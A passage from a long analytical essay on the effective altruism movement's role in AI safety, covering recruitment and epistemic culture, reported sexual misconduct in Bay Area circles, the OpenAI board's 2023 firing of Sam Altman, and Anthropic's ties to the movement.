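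More recent evidence suggests that the field now attracts a wider range of people but still screens them for familiarity with the community. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people on the hiring side. Five of the seven described screening questions that tested how well candidates knew the community, including which events they had attended and whether they used its vocabulary. One vacancy drew 670 applications, and one applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months. Most of the professionals came forward after reading the same researchers' earlier article about hiring, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people.

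The campus clubs still exist. 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026) begins at the first general meeting of a revived effective altruism club at the University of Pennsylvania, with cheap pizza and talk of careers. But who gains from the recruits has changed. A comment in *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* describes most of the field's fellowships as internship programmes for the AI companies, and calls this "fine". Open Philanthropy had hoped that young people inside those companies would push for change, but a company that hires them also gets staff trained at a donor's expense.

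### The researchers who studied the field

The main scholarly study is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues who worked together at Princeton. They examined career advice, web forums, AI forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. They argue that these activities hold together an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of deciding what is true. The same forum can recruit a student, publish the student's first paper and supply the readers who judge it. Paul Edwards, the Stanford fellow in Tiku's feature, had noticed this too. He liked the readable writing on the forums but thought they replaced expert review with "a kind of alternate universe".

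*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the study to describe close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation. It proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would publish enough for outsiders to check their claims.

Ahmed describes the people more mildly than the theory might suggest. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she called most of her interviewees "very earnest" and said that not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. Many seemed to want a place to discuss their worries about AI without being mocked. She had met people who wore the movement's merchandise but denied belonging to it, and said a recent New Yorker article had described the same habit. She probably meant Marantz's *Among the AI Doomsayers* (2024), a portrait of the people most worried about AI. The Center for AI Safety,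 a research nonprofit, links to that article from its website.

Others came for the money. Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that FTX's Future Fund had paid for some computer science professors to take a term off teaching, and that they thought of it as an ordinary grant and did not look into the donor's beliefs. Writers who treat a grant as proof of allegiance may therefore be wrong about some recipients.

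The study and the Washington Post feature are not independent sources. Tiku quoted Ahmed, and Ahmed told Overthink that the study had partly inspired the newspaper's reporting. The study has a critical purpose, and it appeared in a special issue of the journal First Monday for papers about power in AI, some of which had struggled to find a publisher. One editor, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Such review by sympathetic colleagues resembles what Edwards disliked about the AI safety forums. Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine rival groups such as AI ethics in depth, so they can't show that AI safety is more insular than other young fields.

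### What women told TIME

In the San Francisco Bay Area, members of the movement often worked together, shared houses and dated one another, and some of Anthropic's future founders had lived in one such household. In February 2023 TIME published Charlotte Alter's investigation of the risks of this setting. Seven women connected to effective altruism told her about misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. In all, she interviewed more than 30 people who were current or former effective altruists or lived among them. Many of the women asked for anonymity because a few people and organisations controlled the jobs they wanted. Alter checked the women's accounts with others involved and with friends they had told soon afterwards, and against messages and documents from the time.

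Her longest example is about a Victorian house in San Francisco. In late 2021 a woman accused her former boyfriend, one of the house's two leaders, of sexual misconduct. The other leader, a woman who said he had once climbed into her bed without her consent, recommended that he step down. Both women said the other residents then turned on her. The man denied both allegations. San Francisco police confirmed that the women had filed reports but would not say what action they had taken.

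The residents discussed the matter in a shared document. One wrote that between 1% and 10% of people have committed sexual assault, depending on the definition, and concluded that anyone in the house had a 27% to 96% chance of living with someone who had "done something horrible". If a share p of people are guilty, the chance that at least one of n housemates is guilty is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The resident's figures fit a house with about 31 other people:

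- 1 − 0.99^31 = 27%
- 1 − 0.90^31 = 96%

The arithmetic is right, but the residents needed to know how likely this man was to be guilty, given that two women had accused him, and the size of the house has no bearing on that. Alter presents the exchange as an attempt to handle painful allegations with maths.

A mediator then spoke by video with those involved. The female leader recalled the mediator saying, "You should never go to the police", and warning that the worst outcome would be destroying the man's career. The mediator told Alter that people had misrepresented her words, though she agreed that she often advises against involving the police, because it can retraumatise victims. She recommended that both leaders resign, but only the man did. In another dispute, she advised on a complaint against a man she was dating.

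Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism acknowledged that harassment had happened in the movement. She said she had received about 20 complaints a year for seven years, or roughly 140, some about uncomfortable comments and others much more serious. Wise argued that without a membership list nobody could tell whether the problem was worse than elsewhere, but the seven women who gave accounts thought it was especially bad in effective altruism. Wise's count and the women's accounts can't settle this, which would take a survey that asked comparable groups the same questions. The article's estimate that 30% of effective altruists were polyamorous is weaker still, because it came from one former data scientist in the movement.

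Later documents support parts of the investigation. One woman had told Alter that an influential man, whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs, arranged for her to fly to Britain for an interview. She was surprised to find that she would be staying in his home, where he made a crude sexual remark. The man, whom TIME had not named, came forward after publication. In *A statement and an apology* (2023), he wrote about his "blindspots" over attraction and power, and said he hoped to stop others from causing harm in similar ways.

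*CEA's response to sexual harassment* is a later account by someone who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's central organisation. The writer says that a colleague circulated a document containing a sexualised description of the writer's rape, which had happened outside work. Two independent legal reviews and a settlement followed, though a settlement alone doesn't prove a claim.

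### Effective altruists or rationalists?

Ellen Huet's investigation for Bloomberg Businessweek appeared online on 7 March 2023 and in print a week later. One woman told Huet that a rationalist man had introduced her to another as "perfect ratbait". When the woman asked about stories of misconduct by male leaders, her peers dismissed them as small flaws beside the threat of an AI apocalypse. She later accused an AI researcher she had dated of sexual misconduct and went to the police.

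This is the most serious charge in either investigation for AI safety itself, because it alleges that people used the size of the danger from AI as a reason to protect the men working on it. The mediator's alleged concern for an accused man's career, as told to TIME, is similar. But the two articles are not fully independent confirmation, because at least one woman spoke to both reporters.

Whether Huet's article is about effective altruism depends on the version. The web address contains the words "effective altruism's problems". The print version, *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* (Huet, 2023), describes the movement as "part of a wider web" of thinking, funding and living in the technology industry. Effective altruists discussed the article on their own forum under the title *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg*.

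The distinction is sound in some cases. Only about a third of the residents of the San Francisco house were effective altruists, for example, and the house had no formal tie to the movement, though it often hosted the movement's events. In other cases the distinction is nearly arbitrary. Either label would fit the woman who spoke to both reporters, who had started reading effective altruist blogs at 12, according to TIME, and rationalist Harry Potter fan fiction at 14, according to Huet.

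Some of the reported cases arose from effective altruism's own jobs and events, so its organisations can't attribute them to the rationalists. These include the case of the man who steered students towards jobs and the employee's account of the Centre. In another, a woman told TIME that when she was an undergraduate, a man who had held significant roles at two of the movement's organisations spoke at one of its conferences, took her to dinner and quickly suggested that she join his polyamorous relationship.

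### Is "cult" the right word?

Several of the women who spoke to TIME described a "cult-like" dynamic, and one said she felt she was "being sucked into a cult". Tiku told Mukobi that some people found the movement cultish, and he said he understood the concern. Lewis-Kraus had already written of a "chipper doomsday cult", though only to describe how the movement looked from outside, and none of these writers defined the word "cult".

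The word "cult" ordinarily implies a leader whom members may not question, recruiters who hide what the group believes, control over members' homes and incomes, and punishment for people who complain or leave. An outsider can check for each of these. Fear of a catastrophe isn't enough, since many physicists have feared nuclear war without joining a cult. By these tests, the word partly fits some households and social circles in the Bay Area, but it is wrong for effective altruism or AI safety as a whole.

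Effective altruism has no leader who fits the description. It has no formal head or membership list, and its best-known figures have contradicted one another in print for years. Yudkowsky comes closest to a prophet, but only 11% of respondents to the 2023 survey listed his writing as a main influence.

The evidence on recruitment is mixed. Mukobi's email to students didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism, which people deciding whether to join might have wanted to know about. But it did warn of "human extinction or our permanent disempowerment", and a cult usually doesn't reveal its strangest belief so early. The earlier habit of introducing people to the movement through malaria nets was closer to concealment.

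Members' dependence on a small circle of people is the best-documented feature of this community. If the same few people controlled grants, jobs and introductions, the women who feared for their careers had good reason. A job applicant in *New talent is coming to AI safety* held back criticism of an organisation because it was also a reference and was in close contact with other possible employers. Many small professions have this problem, but shared houses are less common in them. Someone who also rents a room from one colleague and is dating another can lose a great deal by making a single complaint.

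There is also some evidence of punishment. In November 2022, one woman wrote on the movement's forum that the movement's culture was hostile to women, but some of the replies upset her so much that she took the post down. One commenter had said it would "pollute the epistemic environment". Another woman said that after she accused a man of sexual coercion, friends cut her off in texts so alike that they seemed to follow a template. These were the acts of individuals, and no published document shows an organisation ordering them. People also leave openly, as did two of the women in Alter's article, who then criticised the movement under their own names in a national magazine.

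## OpenAI: the grant, the board and the firing of Sam Altman

Effective altruism had some influence inside the AI companies through recruits, and at OpenAI people connected to the movement also had votes on the board. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned less than five days later, by which time much of the press had blamed effective altruism for his removal. The movement did have ties to OpenAI, but later evidence suggests its ideas played a much smaller part in the dismissal than the first reports claimed.

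### The grant and the seat

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership, not the money. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for research on alignment and on future policy problems. Open Philanthropy reasoned that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably matter far more than any group that only studied the risks.

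The same page disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties were therefore public before later writers described them, but the conflict of interest remained. Open Philanthropy had judged OpenAI to be one of the two most suitable companies "based in large part" on its technical advisers' views, and at least two of those advisers worked there.

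The size of the $30 million grant drew criticism at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that it was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI didn't need the money and was instead getting the endorsement of a leading AI safety funder. That is plausible, since the grant equaled only 3% of the $1 billion in commitments that OpenAI's founders had announced.

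The seat did not give Karnofsky control. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm, he objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. Notes from the time record him voting against it. The official minutes record him abstaining, and OpenAI says several employees also remember him abstaining. The plan went ahead despite his objection. Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the three years of payments had ended, and Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined it that year.

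### Six directors

| Director in November 2023 | Known tie to effective altruism | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner, AI policy researcher | Former Open Philanthropy employee | Voted for it |
| Tasha McCauley, entrepreneur | Former trustee of Effective Ventures | Voted for it |
| Adam D'Angelo, head of Quora | Director of Moskovitz's software company, Asana | Voted for it |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist | None documented | Voted for it, then changed his mind |
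| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president | None documented | Excluded, and lost his own seat |
| Sam Altman | None beyond the grant | Dismissed |

Before the firing, OpenAI had said that none of its directors were effective altruists. Lovely, in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, rightly rejected this, because Toner and McCauley had deep ties to the movement. But the Semafor article Lovely was answering went too far the other way by claiming that D'Angelo had "deep ties" as well. Semafor cited his work with Moskovitz at Facebook, his seat on Asana's board and the fact that he shared some of the movement's worries about AI. Lovely found Toner's name 87 times on the movement's forum, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's not at all. A name search is a crude test, but none of the longtime members Lovely asked considered D'Angelo an effective altruist.

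A majority of the six-member board was four, so the three outside directors would have needed Sutskever even if all of them had been committed effective altruists. Sutskever had needed the board to change. In a deposition in October 2025, he said he had been waiting for a time when most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. The board had nine members until departures earlier in 2023 cut it to six, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March, as Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* noted.

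The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI #12* that Altman could have filled the empty board seats with allies before the board voted to fire him. Altman's failure to do so did more to make the vote possible than anything the effective altruism movement is known to have done that year.

### What the ideological account needs

The Wall Street Journal published *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI*. Its subheading, which Jayakumar (2023) reproduced on a blog, presented Altman's removal as a sign of the movement's power and of its belief that AI development "must slow down". Semafor's reporters instead argued that the movement's insularity and "strange detachment from practical expertise" had led the directors to mishandle the firing.

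The Journal's headline is right only if effective altruists decided the vote and their movement wanted AI development slowed. They must also have removed Altman because he was going too fast, and been willing to keep him if he had gone more slowly. Two of the four votes came from outside the movement, which makes the first condition less likely.

Many effective altruists wanted to slow AI development, but not all did. The movement's largest funder had given OpenAI money for general support when most of OpenAI's work was advancing the technology, and had written that it expected AI progress to be good for society overall. A director could share the movement's fear of catastrophe and still think that a careful company should remain a leader in AI development.

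Semafor's charge is better supported, at least in part. Sutskever testified that the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced "in board matters", but he was describing the directors, not their philosophy. D'Angelo ran a large company and Sutskever had helped to found one, so Lovely asked how two effective altruists could have made the other directors incompetent.

### The evidence for fear of unsafe AI

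Some of the people involved did worry about safety. An early Atlantic article co-written by Karen Hao described Sutskever growing more concerned about OpenAI's mission as Altman and Brockman pushed for more commercial products. In May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had feared that Altman's behaviour was not conducive to developing AI safely, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

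Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), describes several disputes over safety checks. Altman told the board that a joint safety panel had approved three additions to the GPT-4 model, but Toner asked for the paperwork and found that it had approved only one. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and Altman did not tell the directors. He told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that OpenAI's lawyers had said a later model could skip the panel, but the company's top lawyer said he had given no such advice.

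In each of these cases the directors complained of false or missing information. None of the published accounts describes them demanding that OpenAI delay a model and firing Altman because he refused. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive that weekend, wrote publicly on the Monday, before the Journal and Semafor articles appeared, that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

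The best evidence that the movement's connections mattered comes from the day after the firing. Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Toner told the directors about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take charge. He did not know which side had suggested it. He opposed the merger, remembered Toner as the most supportive director, and said the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. The talks can't show why the directors voted to fire Altman, even though Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, was by then married to Karnofsky and suspicious readers could easily see a plan. The talks were hurried and came after the vote, when the directors were trying to save a company that had just lost its leader.

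Toner also told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. Her claim followed from OpenAI's rules, under which the board owed its duty to humanity and not to investors or staff, though it sounded fanatical to many people. Sutskever agreed that one could imagine circumstances in which she would be right, but he thought OpenAI's situation was nothing like them.

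### Loss of trust

The board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2024) reported that Toner gave her reasons at length on a podcast in May 2024, saying that he had withheld information, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright. As examples, which PYMNTS also listed, she said that the directors learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman hid his involvement with OpenAI's Startup Fund and gave them inaccurate information about safety procedures.

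The ChatGPT example is the weakest. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* accepts that the example is true but not that it shows misconduct, because the underlying model had been available since March 2022, nobody expected the chatbot to become so popular, and no published rule required Altman to tell the board first.

By Hagey's account, summarised in Futurism's *Trial by Fire*, a director learned by chance in the summer of 2023 that there was something odd about who received the profits from OpenAI's Startup Fund. After months of unsatisfactory answers, the board found out that Altman owned the fund. He called this a temporary arrangement made for tax reasons, but he had been presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. An ordinary corporate board would also want to know that, whatever its views on AI risk.

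Altman's attempt to remove Toner from the board involved both safety and trust. In October 2023 she published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic. According to Hagey, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, which McCauley had not said. *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports McCauley's testimony about the incident. By Toner's account, the directors were already seriously discussing Altman's dismissal by then, so the paper can't have started the affair.

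Sutskever's view of that paper suggests that the directors who fired Altman were not a single faction. He thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director. Weeks before casting the vote that made the dismissal possible, he had at one point supported asking Toner, one of the board's two effective altruists, to leave.

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events around Altman's firing. In March 2024 the company announced that the firm had found a breakdown of trust, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the dismissal. The review deserves some suspicion. Two new directors, who had joined after close discussions with Altman, controlled it. People involved said later that the lawyers delivered their findings orally and wrote no report, and OpenAI published only about 800 words. Because OpenAI sells AI products,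 it also had an obvious interest in ruling out safety as the reason.

Toner had the opposite interest, since a stand against dangerous AI would have been a more flattering reason to give her friends in AI safety. Yet in testimony shown at the 2026 trial, she also named no single cause, only a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports both her testimony and Altman's denial. The two hostile parties agree on a cause that suits neither especially well, so it is probably right.

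### Quarrels among managers

Much of the board's information came from Altman's management team. Murati testified that he said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to the Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Hagey reports that Brockman, who was supposed to answer to Murati, went over her head to Altman whenever they disagreed. When she complained, Altman began bringing the head of human resources to his private meetings with her. He had also promised control of research to both Sutskever and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki. None of this involved effective altruism, and no account presents Murati as a member of the movement.

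Sutskever put these complaints into a 52-page document for the outside directors. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he testified he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". The document accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. It also faulted him for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's earlier demands to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had thought the demands unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright, which makes it unlikely that he was acting for the movement's friends at Anthropic.

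The document was a weak basis for such a large decision. Most of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked her stories with several of the people they concerned, because it "didn't occur" to him. He said he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. Mowshowitz argues that if Hagey's facts are right, either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members are lying about what happened. Sutskever's admission leaves open a third possibility, that the directors honestly believed a secondhand case that was partly wrong.

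Sutskever also had a personal stake in the quarrel over research, so some of his anger may have been professional. But he had financial reasons not to criticize Altman. When he gave his deposition, he still owned OpenAI shares and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, yet he repeated under oath that he had believed Altman was a habitual liar.

### How the explanations fit together

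The evidence supports loss of trust as the main reason for Altman's firing. Many of the examples came from disputes among managers, and fear of powerful AI made the directors take them more seriously. Hao writes in *Gods and Demons* that after Anthropic's founders left, more and more of the "Doomers" at OpenAI, the people most afraid of advanced AI, felt that Altman was twisting their safety work to commercial ends. They came to see him as a liar, and therefore as a danger to humanity in his own right. On this account, ideology and character both mattered, because a lie about a safety check is much worse if the product could kill everyone.

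Hao's account explains the mood among OpenAI's safety staff better than it explains the board's vote to fire Altman. She writes that the clash between Doomers and their opponents, the "Boomers", would soon threaten to tear the company apart. But Murati doesn't fit neatly into either camp, and the fund and the promises to rival managers would have caused trouble at any company.

According to Hagey, senior employees at Loopt, Altman's first company, twice asked its board to remove him, partly over a lack of transparency. Loopt's conventional board kept him, and one of its members has denied that the attempts were serious. So people were complaining about Altman's candour long before effective altruists had any say over him. Toner and McCauley may well have been less tolerant than Loopt's board because they thought the stakes were so high. If so, effective altruism did influence the firing,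 though less than the Journal's headline described. OpenAI's unusual legal duties also gave every director reason to be less tolerant.

Toby Ord's reaction fits this reading. *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* quotes him as saying that the board turned out to be unable to fire Altman, "and that was bad". His worry was that nobody could hold the head of OpenAI to account, a separate issue from how fast the company was moving.

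KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with Altman and OpenAI, and that Musk said he would appeal. The case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't decide whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman, though the testimony is relevant to that question.

### Who was talking that week

The directors said almost nothing after their first statement. They were following legal advice, and according to Hagey they were also protecting Murati, who had given them much of their evidence. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* observed that speculation and gossip took over because OpenAI never said what Altman had been less than candid about.

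Altman's side was much easier to reach. He ran his campaign to return from his house in San Francisco, with advisers joining by video and phone. They included Chris Lehane, a crisis communications specialist who has insisted that rogue effective altruists staged a coup. Hoffman told Microsoft's chief executive that the cause might be "effective-altruism craziness". Brian Chesky of Airbnb passed criticism of the board to the journalist Kara Swisher, and The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* then cited her Twitter thread. The investor Vinod Khosla criticized the board under his own name. His *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence* blamed the directors' "religion" of effective altruism and disclosed that his firm owned part of OpenAI.

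Many employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The firing had interrupted a sale of staff shares that valued the company at $86 billion, and the buyer indicated that the deal depended on his return. Employees may have been sincere in defending him, but reporters who called them that week were likely to hear his side.

The ideological story was also the one outsiders could check. Toner's and McCauley's careers were public, while Sutskever had sent his file of screenshots as a disappearing message. The firing also came at a terrible time for effective altruism, 15 days after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried. Fortune (2023) compared "the two Sams" on 20 November, though it described the situation at OpenAI as more complicated. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), published on 19 November, called the directors' reasons "unclear" but still presented the affair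 as a fight between doomers and boomers.

Lovely pointed out that Bankman-Fried had put up $10 million of the $25 million that Semafor raised before its launch. Semafor's article on OpenAI used him as evidence against the movement without disclosing this, although it did mention that he had backed a prediction market popular with effective altruists. The omission was probably careless, since Semafor had disclosed the investment in its reporting a year earlier, but readers of this article needed the information too.

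Some reporters looked early on for explanations other than effective altruism. In 2023 Tiku and Elizabeth Dwoskin wrote that Altman's "polarizing past" hinted at the board's reason for firing him. They pointed to his earlier departure from the start-up investor Y Combinator and to a pattern of clashes that some people attributed to self-interest. Later evidence has supported their focus on Altman's conduct.

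The Wall Street Journal published an extract from Hagey's book in March 2025. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of the extract, describes directors who came to distrust Altman and then failed to persuade the executives and staff. But the extract opens with a dinner at which Peter Thiel warned Altman that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI. Thiel had once been the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, so he knew the AI safety world well, but nothing in Hagey's account of the firing supports his claim. Mowshowitz worried that many people would stop reading after the dinner scene, before they reached the evidence against Thiel's claim.

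Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (April 2026) summarised an article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, who had read Sutskever's memos and found "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

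## Anthropic: how far it is an effective altruist company

Two of OpenAI's directors had ties to effective altruism. At Anthropic, the founders' family and friends, the first investors and much of the early staff had such ties, so if any AI company belonged to the movement, Anthropic did. Its leaders say they are not effective altruists, and between 2023 and 2026 reporters repeatedly compared that statement with the evidence. By the time Anthropic went public in November 2026, reporters were also writing about people in AI safety who had turned against the company.

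### Five accounts

Kevin Roose, in his New York Times feature of July 2023, was the most relaxed about the connection. He described effective altruism as a kind of "Moneyball" for morality, after the book about picking baseball players by statistics. He noticed Anthropic staff wearing clothes from the movement's conferences, and wrote that there were too many ties to keep track of. He gave one set of linked ties as an example. Daniela Amodei's husband, Karnofsky, was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board, and Open Philanthropy's main donor, Moskovitz, had also invested in Anthropic.

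Roose was more troubled that people so afraid of AI were building it. A leaked fundraising document said Anthropic wanted up to $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Dario Amodei gave him three answers:

- Safety researchers need powerful models to study, and a safe model protects nobody if only unsafe ones reach the market.
- Some advances make models both more dangerous and safer, since a model must understand language well to notice that it is breaking a rule.
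- If everyone with a conscience refused to build AI, only people without one would do it.

Roose found the third answer the least convincing, because it assumed that Anthropic's motives would stay pure as competition grew. He still left reassured by the staff's anxiety. Most later criticism of the company has expanded on his doubt about its motives.

Steven Levy's feature in Wired appeared in March 2025, after Bankman-Fried had gone to prison. Daniela Amodei told Levy that she was "not the expert on effective altruism", did not identify with the term and thought it a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, said she had met effective altruists at Anthropic but that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". To help readers judge these remarks, Levy pointed out that Amodei was married to Karnofsky and that Askell had once been married to MacAskill.

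Many members of the movement's forum called the remarks dishonest. One defender replied that the quotations came to only 44 words and that the article made the links clear. Amodei was entitled to reject the label, but her claim about expertise is harder to believe, because the couple's 2017 wedding website said they were both "excited about effective altruism". Some forum members thought it unfair to quote a wedding page, but it described her own views at the time. In a later interview she compared herself to someone who shares parts of a political ideology without a political affiliation, which fits the evidence much better.

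Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, also from 2025, pays more attention to ideas. In the chapter "Gods and Demons", Hao writes that the growing AI safety community "swelled Anthropic's ranks" and that the company built its reputation on being more principled than OpenAI.

Gideon Lewis-Kraus made the sharpest charge about the company's silence in *What Is Claude?* (The New Yorker, February 2026), writing that after Bankman-Fried's fall the leadership "began to pretend that effective altruism did not exist". On an early visit he met Evan Hubinger, an employee wearing a T-shirt with the movement's logo, and Lewis-Kraus's minder from the press office messaged a colleague in dismay. Lewis-Kraus found the minder's worry easier to understand a few weeks later, when David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, called Anthropic part of a "doomer cult".

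The scene is good evidence that the press office disliked the association, but Lewis-Kraus exaggerated in two places. He wrote that Amodei had suggested to Wired that she was "only dimly aware" of the movement, when she had said she was no expert on it and did not accept the label. The company also did not hide every link, since the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism openly held a post in its governance in 2025. It was certainly reticent, though, and made no announcement when Karnofsky joined in January 2025. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported it a month later.

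Fortune published *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) on 28 November 2026, nine days after Anthropic went public. Beatrice Nolan spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company. She took its early connection to effective altruism as settled and asked whether Anthropic had abandoned the people who helped to create it.

### Lewis-Kraus in 2022 and 2026

Lewis-Kraus's 2022 article, *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism*, was about the movement and presented AI as one of its stranger concerns. His 2026 article was about AI and discussed the movement in a few paragraphs on where Anthropic had found its money and staff.

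His view of the danger also seems to have shifted. In the first article he suspected that worrying about distant catastrophes was comforting and "convenient" for the people who did it. In the second he called the movement's fixation on AI risk "precocious", conceding that its members had noticed something early. By then he was watching philosophers and computer scientists test a system that its makers could not explain. In one experiment, Claude ran an office shop badly, and a rush for discounted tungsten cubes cut its net worth by 17% in a day. The articles do not show when or why his view changed, but ChatGPT was released between them.

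Lewis-Kraus also had much less freedom to look around at Anthropic than he had had in Oxford. He reports in *What Is Claude?* that eight of the company's ten floors were closed to outsiders and that someone escorted him to the bathroom. He thought the secrecy was probably justified, because people sometimes loitered outside with telephoto lenses, but it meant the company could control most of what he saw.

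In both articles he found people managing appearances. The movement's leaders in 2022 were softening how they expressed an opinion they held about climate change, and Anthropic was playing down where many of its people had come from.

One reader, an author whose books Anthropic had used without permission, objected that Lewis-Kraus called most of the people he met at the company honest but left out its $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books. The omission matters because the article is about a company that presents itself as the good guys.

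### The founders

Dario Amodei's history is the best evidence for calling Anthropic an effective altruist company. He was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge, so he probably signed it before anyone had chosen the name "effective altruism". He also wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog. His sister remembers him as a fan of GiveWell in 2007 or 2008, just after it started, and both siblings gave to it in their twenties. This history is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the siblings sympathised with some of the movement's ideas but never formally identified with it.

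By 2016 Dario and Daniela Amodei shared a house on Delano Avenue in San Francisco with Karnofsky, then Daniela's fiancé. A Wall Street Journal investigation by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin, which also ran in To Vima, describes an argument there with Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Brockman thought AI developers should tell all 300 million Americans what was coming. Dario Amodei and Karnofsky doubted it was wise to broadcast the boldest predictions, and Amodei wanted to tell the government first. Brockman concluded that they did not want the public to know. He had also become interested in effective altruism through Karnofsky, so having friends in the movement did not determine which side people later took.

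All seven of Anthropic's founders have pledged most of their wealth to charity, but the evidence of early involvement in the movement mostly concerns the Amodeis. The accounts contain far less about the other five, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah.

It is also unclear how much the founders' beliefs explain their leaving OpenAI. Hao treats belief as the main reason, writing that the founders took the possibility of AI devastating civilisation much more seriously than Altman did. Former employees gave Nolan a similar explanation, though some added that Altman and Dario Amodei had clashed personally.

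Hagey and Jin found a lot of ordinary office conflict. Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI in 2018 if Altman kept Brockman and Ilya Sutskever from running the company, then learned that Altman had told those two they could fire him. Later, Amodei and his sister Daniela kept Brockman off OpenAI's language-model project. Altman accused the siblings of encouraging colleagues to complain about him to the board, which included Daniela's husband. The siblings denied it. Amodei also felt that he got too little credit, and was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were meeting Barack Obama without him.

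In the Atlantic in September 2026, Roose returned to the break after interviewing more than 150 people. A Chinese summary by 龙, *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, traces Amodei's distrust to a 2017 proposal to auction governments the rights to OpenAI's future technology. Amodei wrote to colleagues that December that the plan could worsen an arms race and lead to human rights abuses. OpenAI told the Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling such technology to any country. Hagey and Jin also describe a plan to sell to governments and say Amodei considered resigning over it.

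The dated email shows that Amodei objected on moral grounds three years before he left. But someone with no interest in effective altruism could have objected to selling powerful technology to rival governments, or resigned over a broken promise. The movement's ideas can't explain the quarrels over credit, but they probably made Altman's conduct look more dangerous to the founders, as they later did to some of OpenAI's directors.

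Shortly before leaving, Amodei wrote a memo contrasting "market" companies, which sell useful products, with "public good" companies, which study the dangers of AI. He thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market. The memo is the clearest statement of what he meant to build, and critics of the IPO could fairly hold him to it.

### The first investors

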